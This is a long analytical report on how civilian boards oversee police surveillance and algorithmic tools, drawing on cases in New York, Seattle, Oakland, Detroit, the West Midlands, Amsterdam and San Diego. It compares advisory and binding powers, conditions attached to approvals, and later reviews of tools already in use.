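New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act became law in July 2020. The council had considered versions of it since 2017 and passed it during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Because the council cannot require its own approval for police tools, the act relies on publicity.

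The police must publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before they use a new technology. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner has another 45 days to publish a final version. The commissioner must consider the comments but doesn't have to follow them. No board takes part. The city's inspector general for the police checks every year whether the force has complied.

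The police published 36 policies for tools they already had, as drafts in January 2021 and in final form that April. The tools included facial recognition, drones, cell-site simulators and licence plate readers. In November 2022 the inspector general reported that the police had largely met the letter of the law, but that the policies were too general to tell the public much. Some covered several technologies at once. Many repeated the same wording, and the policies often didn't name the outside agencies that could receive data. The police also took the act to require them to assess whether their written policies would affect some groups more than others, so they didn't assess whether the technologies would.

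The inspector general made 15 recommendations. One concern was that the police could add new tools to existing policies, and in 2023 they added a four-legged robot to a policy for cameras.

In April 2025 the council passed three amendments that dealt with several of these gaps. They require a separate policy for each technology, more detail on who outside the force can get the data, a list of surveillance tools to be given to the inspector general, and regular audits of facial recognition.

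The POST Act cannot block a deployment because it doesn't require the police to get anyone else's approval. It did give the inspector general policies to check, and without that office, readers might have mistaken the 36 policies for full disclosure. But the council took almost five years to require details that a board with the power to send policies back could have requested at its first meeting.

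### Advice: Seattle's cameras and crime centre

In 2024 Seattle's police asked for street cameras and a real-time crime centre. The centre's software combines camera feeds, emergency calls and other data so that staff can direct officers during an incident. The city's community working group advised against the plan. On 8 October the council voted 8–1 to approve both.

The first cameras covered parts of downtown, Aurora Avenue North and the Chinatown-International District. Supporters argued that a short-staffed police force needed the help. Mayor Bruce Harrell had dropped a third part of the plan, sensors that detect gunshots, before the vote. Campaigners had opposed those sensors for years, so his decision can't be attributed to the working group.

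The crime centre opened in May 2025. On 9 September the council voted 7–2 to add cameras around Garfield High School, the Capitol Hill nightlife district and the stadiums. Outside researchers had not yet finished evaluating the first cameras, which the city had presented as a pilot.

No rule required Seattle's council members to explain why they disagreed with the working group. The impact reports for earlier tools include written replies from the city's chief technology officer. That is better than no reply, but the officer belongs to the administration that proposed the tools and doesn't speak for the council members who vote on them.

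A board can have less power than this. In August 2026 the police in Palm Springs, California, set up a five-member citizen board to address concerns about surveillance technology, as Avila (2026) reports in *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras*. The members include technology experts and critics of police surveillance. But the board reports to the police, who have not named its members publicly, so residents can't check the members' interests or ask them what they advised.

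### Advice that officials must answer in public

A city can make a board's advice harder to ignore, without giving up any legal authority, by requiring the council or the police chief to reply to each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. No American surveillance board appears to have a strict version of this rule, but California has long had one for recommendations from its civil grand juries, panels of residents who investigate local government.

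Under state law, a city council or county board has 90 days to respond to a civil grand jury's report, and an elected county official has 60. For each recommendation, they must say that they have carried it out, that they will do so by a stated date, that they need up to six months to study it, or that they will not carry it out because it is unwarranted or unreasonable, in which case they must explain why.

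Officials can still refuse in writing without explaining much. The written reply mainly helps later readers see what officials rejected and whether they kept their promises. A surveillance board could raise the same point again at the next renewal review.

Board members may resign if officials keep overruling them, as two members of Berkeley's advisory police board did in January 2026. In their letter, published by the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), they accepted that the city would not always take the board's advice, but objected to repeated reversals, delays in getting information, and "ongoing rollbacks of policies previously agreed to after extensive research and collaboration". Under a duty to reply, the city could still have rolled back those policies, but it would have had to defend each change.

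### Oakland's dispute over Flock cameras

In 2025 Oakland's commission, a council committee and the full council each reached a different result on the same proposal.

Flock Safety, a company based in Georgia, owns the licence plate readers it installs and lets subscribing police forces search the data they collect, sometimes including data from cameras in other places. The company came to Oakland in 2024, when the California Highway Patrol hired it to install 480 cameras in the city and on nearby highways, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). Oakland's police got access through a three-year agreement with the patrol.

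The police then sought their own two-year contract for $2.25 million. It would keep about 290 plate readers, add 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and let the police connect privately owned cameras to their network.

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) put the new camera policy on its agenda in May and again in September, when it also scheduled an item on sharing license plate data with federal immigration authorities. In October the commission voted 4–2 to recommend that the council reject the policy, as Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* reports. The police needed the policy before they could bring in private camera feeds. Commissioners worried that federal authorities could access the data and that it could be used in immigration and abortion cases, according to Briefly's *Oakland council committee rejects Flock surveillance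 camera expansion*.

On 18 November the council's Public Safety Committee spent more than three hours on comments and discussion. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, most of them against the contract. The committee split 2–2, with Charlene Wang and Ken Houston in favour and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown against. Oakland North reported that the tie meant the contract would not go to the full council.

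The contract went to the full council four weeks later. The Rules and Legislation Committee, which sets the council's agenda, scheduled the vote. This surprised many people, who had expected an amended version to return to the Public Safety Committee first, according to Local News Matters. Brown and Wang sat on both committees.

At the council meeting on 16 December, 145 members of the public spoke. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza of the Oakland police said that data from the readers had led to 98 arrests since July 2024 and helped officers recover 32 vehicles and 29 guns. In November he had described individual cases without saying how many crimes the cameras had helped to solve. He also credited the cameras with deterring crime and pointed to falling homicides and carjackings. Neither set of figures shows what would have happened without the readers. Some business owners and residents thought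 the cameras were essential in a city with 509 police officers, where a study had recommended 877.

The council approved the contract 7–1, with only Fife against. Brown voted for it after she and Wang proposed extra limits on data sharing and a series of audits. Janani Ramachandran, a self-described Flock sceptic, said the city had many safeguards and needed the system.

### Which limits came from the commission

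Several groups raised the same objections, so the commission's influence is hard to separate from theirs. The table compares what each group asked for with the limits listed by Local News Matters and in Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*.

| Limit added by the council | Link to the commission |
|---|---|
| No sharing with immigration authorities | Close: the commission raised this risk, as did residents and campaigners |
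| No sharing for out-of-state investigations into reproductive or gender care | Close on abortion, which the commission had raised |
| Two separate approvals before police share data with anyone new | Possible: it responds to the concern about outside access |
| Five independent audits in two years | Possible: the commission had complained about missing audits in 2021 |
| A new tender within 18 months | Weak: campaigners had objected to the lack of competition |

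The resolution in the City of Oakland agenda item waived the usual competitive tendering. A coalition letter that the ACLU of Northern California published in November criticized the waiver, arguing that Axon, Motorola and Genetec sold similar systems. The new tender addresses that complaint. It may lead to a different vendor, but it doesn't by itself reduce surveillance.

The ban on sharing data with immigration authorities is the limit most likely to have begun with the commission. But the commission had asked the council to reject the policy, and the council approved it with conditions. On the scale for coding a board's minutes, this is a recommended block that ended as a conditioned approval.

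The contract was still unsigned in August 2026. The police had told the council that they needed the additional cameras to keep reducing crime, but those cameras had not been installed and the private feeds had not been connected, according to the local council watcher interviewed by the Oakland Review of Books. He did not know why, but guessed that police were still using the existing readers through their agreement with the Highway Patrol. The independent audits were due over the term of the contract, so the delay may have postponed them too.

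### Oakland's commission in 2026

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission reported that two of its nine seats were vacant in November 2025. Commissioner Lou Katz later appealed for applicants in *Oakland’s Privacy Advisory Commission (PAC) needs new commissioners*. He counted four vacancies, including his own seat, which he still held although his term had expired.

By June 2026 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission listed five members, the minimum it needs to meet, so one absence would have prevented a vote. A sixth member attended in July. That month the mayor nominated two more, but a resident objected that both worked for the same company, one as the other's superior, according to the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission*. Neither was on the commission's member list in September.

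The lists don't give reasons for the departures, so they are not evidence of a protest over Flock. But members' frustration went back several years. The Oaklandside reported that in 2021 two commissioners privately asked the chair, Brian Hofer, whether they should resign in protest at the police's failure to hand over records. The council's Public Safety Committee had ordered the police to produce those records instead of following the commission's advice to suspend the plate readers.

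The remaining members approved most of what came before them. At its June 2026 meeting, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission voted 5–0 that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safeguarded. It also supported letting police share plate data with two other city departments for illegal dumping cases, and asked for evidence the following year on whether the sharing worked. The vote doesn't necessarily contradict the one in October, because the earlier proposal would have added private cameras, while the June report covered the readers already in use. But several members had also left between the two votes.

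In July the commission received a report about a regional intelligence centre that had searched Oakland's Flock data 374 times between October 2024 and November 2025. The centre had let another organisation run searches on its behalf, and police decided that some of these broke a state law on sharing plate data. Police had cut off the centre's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026). In June, members had found that civil liberties were safeguarded, and the minutes of that meeting record no discussion of these searches. A veto would help such a board only if it also had a reliable way to find out what had gone wrong.

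The commission could still make small changes. In April 2026 the police used an annual report on their crime database to ask for a new vendor. The commission voted 5–1 to remove the request and to require any new vendor to follow the existing use policy. The vote prevented the police from getting support for a purchase through a report about something else.

### Binding power: Detroit's police board

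Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners comes closest to having a veto. Under the city charter, it sets police policy in consultation with the chief and with the mayor's approval. Voters elect seven of the 11 members by district, and the mayor appoints the other four with the council's consent. The board also handles complaints and other police business, so surveillance technology is only a small part of its work.

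The police bought facial recognition software in 2017 under a contract of about $1 million that the city council had approved. They then used it for about two years without a policy from the board. By the time the board debated one in 2019, the city had paid for the system and officers were used to it. The meetings were heated, and at one in July, police arrested commissioner Willie Burton, an opponent of the technology, after the chair ruled him out of order.

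On 19 September 2019 the board voted 8–3 to approve a policy. The policy allowed searches using still images, and only when officers were investigating violent crimes or the most serious home invasions. It prohibited searching live video or using the technology for immigration enforcement.

Two wrongful arrests show what these conditions could and could not prevent. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after a facial recognition search wrongly pointed to him. The search took place before the board's policy existed, and the policy would have barred it for a theft of that kind. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. The policy allowed that search because the case concerned a carjacking, which is a violent crime.

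The rules on what officers could do with a match changed later, largely because of lawsuits. After Woodruff sued in 2023, the police chief announced tighter rules on photo line-ups. In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000. Under the settlement, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match, or put the person in a line-up without other evidence. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

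The board had the authority to write such rules in 2019. Its policy limited when police could search but did too little to control what happened after a match. The board's power over policy also did not let it stop the original purchase, which was up to the council.

### Did binding boards refuse more often?

The few known cases don't suggest it. The Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners, whose five civilian members set policy for the city's police, also has binding power. It approved a drone trial 3–1 in 2017 and a facial recognition policy in 2021. With Detroit's vote, that makes three decisions by two boards, all approvals with conditions.

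Advisory boards have said no several times, including Oakland's in 2021 and 2025. In November 2025, San Diego's board advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026), but it was overruled. In November 2026, Marin County's new civilian oversight commission unanimously recommended that the sheriff immediately stop using plate readers, as Rios Mace (2026) reports in *Flock cameras under scrutiny*.

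These examples cannot give a refusal rate for either kind of board, because nobody has compiled all their decisions and news coverage favours disputes. The two binding boards are also general police commissions, responsible for the whole force, whereas Oakland and San Diego created theirs specifically to look at privacy. Measuring the effect of a veto would require privacy boards that differ mainly in their power, and there don't seem to be any.

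A veto might make a board more cautious about blocking a technology, because its members may have to answer for a crime that police say the technology would have solved. Members who can only advise may recommend a ban knowing that the council will make the final choice. Agencies may also settle their differences with a binding board before submitting a proposal.

Elected councils can already refuse a technology, and some do. In February 2026, Mountain View's council voted unanimously to end its Flock contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). An audit had found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge. Oakland's council heard similar concerns about Flock but imposed conditions instead.

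### Choosing how much power to give

The main argument for a veto is that it would give police the same reason to improve their proposals that researchers have when an ethics board can reject their studies. The main argument against it is that unelected volunteers could block a tool that elected council members want, and voters couldn't directly remove those volunteers. In some places, a city charter or state law may also prevent a council from handing this decision to a board.

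A veto also makes it more important that the council can fill seats if the mayor does not. If the police need the board's approval, a mayor could block every proposal by appointing no one, leaving the board unable to meet. If the law instead lets proposals through when the board doesn't vote, the mayor could avoid scrutiny the same way.

One compromise is to let the council overrule the board only by a two-thirds majority. This would not have changed the main decisions in Oakland or Seattle, where the councils voted 7–1, 8–1 and 7–2. It would matter in a closely divided council, such as Chico's, which approved police equipment 4–3.

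A procedural rule might have had more effect in Oakland. If the commission recommends rejection, the law could require the proposal to pass the relevant council committee before it reaches a full vote. The 2–2 tie would then have kept the Flock contract in committee until someone amended the proposal or a member changed their vote. But two committee members could also hold up a proposal that most of the council supports, so the full council should be able to bring it to a vote after a set period.

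For most cities, a reasonable minimum is to require approval by the elected council and a written answer to the board. In its resolution, the council should list the board's objections and state which it accepted, which it rejected and why. The public record still doesn't show which of Oakland's December limits came from its commission. A written answer would show this and give the commission specific promises to check.

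The board also needs staff. In 2021, Oakland's commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and its only dedicated support came from a city official who had other duties. Hofer told The Oaklandside that he didn't think the model could "work at all without an inspector general". Seattle's privacy programme had 18 people, three of them working full-time on the surveillance ordinance, but the city council still overruled the working group in 2024. Staff can't replace a veto, but volunteers with a veto and no staff would have to trust the police's account of much of what they approved.

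## Approving with conditions

Boards seldom refuse a deployment, so most of their influence comes from the conditions they attach. Real conditions change what an agency may do with a tool or what it has to prove before using it, while cosmetic ones change a policy's wording or require staff to think about a problem without anyone checking the result. The data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police, in England, has published advice of both kinds.

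### Graded advice in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools such as crime forecasts and reoffending scores. The following year, the area's elected police and crime commissioner created a committee to advise on the lab's projects. Its members are unpaid. They include data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and residents, along with representatives of the force and the commissioner.

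The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* set out the procedure. The lab presents a project, answers questions and leaves before the members discuss it. The committee then gives written advice in one of six forms:

- approve the project
- approve it with minor amendments
- approve it with major amendments
- reject it
- ask the lab for more information
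- continue or change course, if the force has already acted on the lab's findings

The advice is not binding. A chief constable or commissioner who doesn't follow it must tell the committee and normally give reasons, but has no fixed deadline for doing so. An approved project should also return to the committee when the force proposes to act on the findings, and again when the results are known.

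The committee's meetings are private, but its briefing papers, minutes and advice go online unless they are confidential. A presentation on a voice recognition project called Amy was published despite its "official sensitive" markings, and a news story followed. In March 2024 the committee agreed to write a procedure for checking papers before publication, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024).

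### Counting one meeting's outcomes

The September 2023 advice in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2023) gives an outcome for every project the committee considered that day.

| Outcome | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | A checking tool for the professional standards department |
| Proceed with minor amendments | 1 | Planning of police patrols |
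| Proceed with major amendments | 0 | |
| Reject | 0 | |
| More information needed | 5 | A trial of patrols in violent areas, a stalking risk model, early signs of serious violence, research with young people, officer visibility |

The committee advised that only two of the seven projects go ahead, though it rejected none. The other five count as pending on the scale for coding a board's minutes. One meeting is too small a sample to give a typical rate, and nobody has published a full count of the committee's outcomes.

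The labels also don't reliably show what the committee asked for. The project marked "proceed" came with a request to report back on the results and lessons learned. The "minor amendments" to the patrol project were a recommendation to consider how to coordinate it with another project. So the approval without amendments had the more useful condition. Counting only the letters would also mislead a reader, because the advice uses "C" for minor amendments, while the 2019 terms use it for major ones.

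### Two projects that came back

The committee made its most specific request about the patrol trial. The analysts had compared each violent area with itself at different times. Members doubted that the results were statistically significant and noted that the analysis left out violence linked to nightlife. Before anyone used the results further, members wanted a comparison between separate areas, the missing data, and a check over a longer distance for violence that had moved elsewhere.

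An update in March 2024 confirmed that the responsible chief superintendent had been briefed on the study's caveats and understood them. The new analysis does not appear in the minutes. The lab was absent that day and due to give further updates at the next meeting, so it may have done the work later. But the committee should not count the briefing as meeting the request, because it did not strengthen the weak evidence.

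The other project went better. The region's Violence Reduction Partnership planned surveys, interviews and focus groups that would include children. In September the committee asked which ages the research would cover, how it would avoid distressing participants and how it would keep them anonymous. The presenter returned in March and answered each question. The minimum age would be 11, the research would use different methods for younger and older teenagers, and a risk assessment would deal with distress. Members then asked for an independent complaints contact, and the presenter agreed.

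A reader could check each of these changes against the project's documents. Even so, members decided at the end of the meeting to steer future presenters away from general research ethics, which they considered outside the committee's purpose.

### What the 2024 study found

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the committee's influence. The researchers, led by Northumbria University, interviewed 26 people: ten from the committee, six from the lab and police, and ten community representatives. They also read the committee's published papers and observed two of the lab's tools.

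Marion Oswald, who led the project, had chaired the committee since it began, and a second researcher was also a member. Colleagues with no direct link to the committee selected the committee and lab interviewees and analysed their interviews, but one of the two members helped with some data collection and one did much of the writing. Praise for the committee therefore deserves less weight than changes that outsiders can confirm in the documents. The study's criticisms are more persuasive because they went against its leader's interest.

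In one clear case from the interviews, a project stopped partly because of the committee. The Most Serious Violence model was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Members kept objecting that its reported accuracy of 54% was too low, which kept the model under scrutiny. Staff then found a coding error and learned that the true figure was much lower.

Another interviewee said the projects that ended were the best evidence that police listened to the committee. But counting all of them would exaggerate the committee's influence. In July 2020 the lab dropped a flawed project without needing any advice, and the committee commended it, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

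The committee also influences projects before it sees them. One interviewee, from either a lab or the police, described telling colleagues that a proposal wasn't fit to put before the committee and that they should think about how its members would respond.

Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory* (2024) reported that the committee's work "did not impede operational policing". The researchers did not measure delays or changes in crime, so this finding relies mainly on what people told them. One police interviewee disagreed and complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission. The committee cannot give or refuse permission, so the delay came from how the force treated its advice.

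### One model over five years

The longest case in the study is a model for integrated offender management, in which local police teams supervise people who have offended and try to help them stop. The model gives each person a harm score based on their past crimes, drug misuse and police intelligence. It also forecasts whether they will commit a high-harm crime in the next two years.

The lab first presented the model in April 2019. Committee members asked how it turned written records into data. The lab brought a list of inputs to the next meeting, but 13 of them had labels such as "topic1_max_value", which would mean little to a lay member. The committee also asked whether the inputs could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity. A lab or police interviewee said the lab tested this and found they could not. The lab did not change the model as a result.

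The clearest change was to the stop-and-search data. Police stop some groups more often than others, so records of searches that found nothing could carry that bias into the model. The lab removed those records because of the committee's concerns, and the briefing papers confirm this. A police interviewee said the model was no less accurate or effective afterwards.

A harder dispute was over people whom police suspected but never charged. The original model and its first rebuild left out suspect data on people who were not already offenders. In 2022 the lab's own evaluation recommended using suspect data, partly because offender managers already relied on it. By then the model's forecasts had these results:

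| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | The model found 75% of those who went on to high-harm crime |
| Specificity | 0.93 | It correctly cleared 93% of those who did not |
| Precision | 0.38 | Of those it flagged, 38% went on to high-harm crime |

These figures imply that about 5% of the offenders went on to high-harm crime. In a group of 1,000, the model would flag about 107 people, of whom 41 would go on to commit such a crime. Its overall accuracy is 92% despite the many false flags, because most people in the group were never going to commit such a crime and were easy to clear.

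In November 2022 a member objected that data on suspects "fundamentally changed the nature of 'offender' management", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023). Oswald and colleagues found no sign in the minutes that members commented on the fall in precision, which shows that a committee can miss a technical problem even with data scientists on it.

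The lab returned in June 2024 with a rebuilt model and a proposal to use data about suspects in the harm score, which it argued would make some scores more accurate. Some members still worried about the presumption of innocence and about many more people being flagged as high risk. They asked for assurance on when police could flag someone solely because of a suspicion. This was still unresolved when the study appeared that September.

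The stop and search records were a specific dataset, so the lab could remove them and outsiders could check that it had. The limit on suspect data lasted for years, but the lab could reopen the question when it wanted better results. Both conditions probably had a modest practical effect, because the lab's 2022 evaluation found that offender managers made little use of the forecasts.

### Conditions that nobody could follow up

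The study found no public project-by-project record of whether the force had followed the committee's advice. Members had a tracker, but some considered it inadequate. One member hoped the committee was making a real difference but could not see it.

The 2019 terms let committee members review projects in use, but no clear procedure existed for bringing those projects back. Members also often lacked information about how officers would use a tool. The lab complained that advice sometimes came without an explanation and that, on rare occasions, staff mistook one concern for another because the minutes weren't detailed enough. Oswald and colleagues recommended publishing what happened to each piece of advice, giving reasons for it, and agreeing when each live project would return.

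By March 2024 the committee had decided to give projects a date for reporting back, and the stalking model shows why this was needed. In September 2023 members worried that the model would miss dangerous people and wrongly flag others, and they asked for more information. The lab had no update in March. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* still describes the same worry and says that the panel asked the project to return "after further development", but it gives no date.

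The committee now has updated terms and the longer name used in the report's title. The report describes better results with an AI chatbot that handles calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a person, and a redesign let callers bypass the chatbot to reach one. Anyone can check both changes by calling.

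The panel also suggested that software for searching video evidence be used only for serious crimes. The report says that the panel's concerns contributed to the policy on using the software, but not whether the policy includes that limit. There is still no count of the projects the panel approved, amended or rejected.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An advisory group in Amsterdam went further and asked the city to stop a project called Smart Check. City staff had begun designing it in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a job then done by caseworkers. A wrongly chosen applicant could face delayed payments, requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit. More than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong.

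Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains that the model gave each applicant a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as their assets and past benefit claims. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

In late 2021 staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the experiment. Members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate.

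In response to the council's advice, the city cut the number of variables and removed age, though the council had asked for a different change. The city continued the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

City staff tested the first model in 2022 on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the results depended on the measure of fairness.

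| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

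To correct the model, staff changed how much each past case counted in its training. They gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to cases in which one had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost removed the gap between the two groups on the city's chosen measure. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the table's last measure grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. A condition that a model must be "fair" would be almost meaningless here, because staff could meet it on one measure while failing it on another.

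### The pilot and the end of the project

The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months in 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application that needed investigating barely changed.

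The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the test for bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about the pilot's design. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers.

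In early November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He thought that the risk of unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the need for the model was unproven. Staff wanted about one more year to improve the model. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. He later told city council members that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". The council agreed with his decision the following April.

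The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It returned to a caseworker process that its own tests had found biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the Pulitzer Center that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

### When to ask for a trial

The Participation Council gave its advice 20 months before the project ended. Following it would have spared the 1,600 applicants a live experiment and saved part of the project's budget. But in 2022 the city had approvals from other bodies and a plausible plan to remove the bias. The pilot gave the official in charge results from real applications, which were harder to dismiss than a warning.

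The results were not the only influence on the decision, because de Zwart's advice arrived in the same month and the council had raised concerns about discrimination from the start. The council also objected to processing every applicant's data to look for a small amount of fraud, which even a perfectly unbiased model would have done. A trial couldn't settle that objection, because whether such processing is acceptable is a political judgement.

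A board should therefore ask for a trial when the dispute is about how well a tool works, and advise directly when it is about whether the agency should use such a tool at all. The trial is safer if the tool runs in the background while staff make the real decisions. The board should also agree beforehand which result will end the project, since supporters can otherwise ask for another year whatever the trial shows.

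### Four tests for a condition

A useful condition is specific, checkable, dated and costly to ignore.

| Test | A condition that fails | A condition that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Consider how two patrol projects fit together | Remove searches that found nothing from the model |
| Checkable | Treat all groups fairly | Keep the gap in wrongful flags between named groups below a stated limit |
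| Dated | Return after further development | Hold a new tender within 18 months, as Oakland's council required in 2025 |
| Costly to ignore | Tell the committee if you reject its advice | Keep the tool switched off until the board has the test results |

If a board sets a numerical limit, staff may improve that figure while making others worse, as happened in Amsterdam. The board can ask for several measures and say in advance which one its decision will depend on.

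The last test is the hardest for an advisory board to meet, because it can't impose a penalty itself. It can recommend that the council or chief constable write one into the approval. For example, permission could lapse if a report is late, or the vendor could go unpaid until an audit is complete. For the stalking model, a condition might bar police from using it until the lab has tested it on a year of past cases, published how many dangerous people it missed and how many others it wrongly flagged, and shown that both figures are below limits set by the panel. If the results didn't arrive within six months, the project would end unless the chief constable publicly approved an extension.

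## Reviewing a technology after approval, and withdrawing it

A condition with a deadline achieves little unless someone reviews the tool once it is in use. Annual reports are meant to prompt that review, but by early 2022 California's surveillance ordinances had not forced any agency to give up a tool. In November 2026, however, San Diego's council ended a network of licence plate readers that it had approved in 2023 and renewed in 2025.

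### Approval against the board's advice

A decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on a streetlight system that its sustainability department presented as a way to study traffic and parking. Police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018 and lost access to it in 2020, when the system shut down after a public outcry. This account comes from a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, a campaign group formed during the streetlight dispute.

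In 2023 San Diego police asked for 500 new streetlight cameras, this time with plate readers from Flock Safety. In June the city's Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the council reject them. Police said the surveillance ordinance prevented them from disclosing some documents before the review, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). The council narrowed the ordinance in July. In August it approved the cameras 7–2 and the readers 6–3, and police began using them in 2024.

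### The first renewal

San Diego's ordinance requires a yearly review with the same steps as Oakland's: a police report, advice from the board and a council vote. The city's license plate readers first came up for renewal in December 2025 (OB Rag, *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?*, 2025).

By then the board had good reason to worry about who could see the data. KPBS, citing the police department's annual report, said police had shared plate data with federal agencies 62 times in 2024. According to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, a board report criticised the department's audits and documented sharing with US Customs and Border Protection that breached SB 34, California's 2015 law on plate reader data.

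A wrong setting had also let outside agencies search the city's data directly. Mayor Todd Gloria said this had lasted only briefly and involved agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a compilation of other outlets' reporting, reports nearly 13,000 of these searches and lists Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among the agencies.

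On 5 November 2025, in the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), members advised the council to stop using the readers until police had:

- obtained a written statement from Flock that it had followed the use policy, and that nobody had accessed the data beyond what police had already reported
- arranged for someone to review Flock's security audits regularly
- summarised residents' complaints in full and answered them
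- set out in writing which data protection tasks belonged to police and which to the city's IT department

An earlier draft from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board recommended approval "contingent on" changes to the police's annual report. Under that wording, police could have kept the readers on while they made the changes. The final version would have kept the readers off until police finished, which would have given police a reason to hurry.

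The council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to set the advice aside. On 9 December, the full council renewed all 54 police technologies. It approved 52 unanimously, the streetlight cameras 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*. Police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's dozens of recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. Agreeing to consider a recommendation is a weak commitment, but the police chief said the department had already expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing.

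Police supported renewal with figures that are hard to interpret. They credited the readers with helping in about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests, and cited a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. The fall doesn't show that the readers worked, because police only started using them during 2024 and gave no comparison with areas that had none. The board had raised a similar problem in its memo, where it noted that the readers had helped with 11 homicide cases and asked how many homicides the city had in a year.

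### From renewal to withdrawal

The next review began on 1 February 2026, when police lieutenant Kellington asked to present the case for continuing all 54 technologies (*Notification and Privacy Advisory Board Scheduling Request*, 2026). On 30 April, the board unanimously accepted 53 of them and unanimously rejected the readers until police had fully addressed its recommendations (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026).

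At the same meeting, the city attorney told board members that a deal for another Flock product, Nova, was only a trial and not for them to review. Nobody had told the board about the deal beforehand. Its chair, Tim Blood, asked the mayor and the city attorney for a more formal process, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026).

Around June, a majority of the council voted to continue the Flock contract despite the board's vote in April. Opposition grew over the following months, mostly because of immigration enforcement. In September the local ACLU foundation sued the city and its police over the license plate readers. In October council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the technology several times, withdrew his support. He said families and workers feared the cameras were being used in the federal crackdown on immigrants, according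 to a KPBS story that PANA reposted as *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

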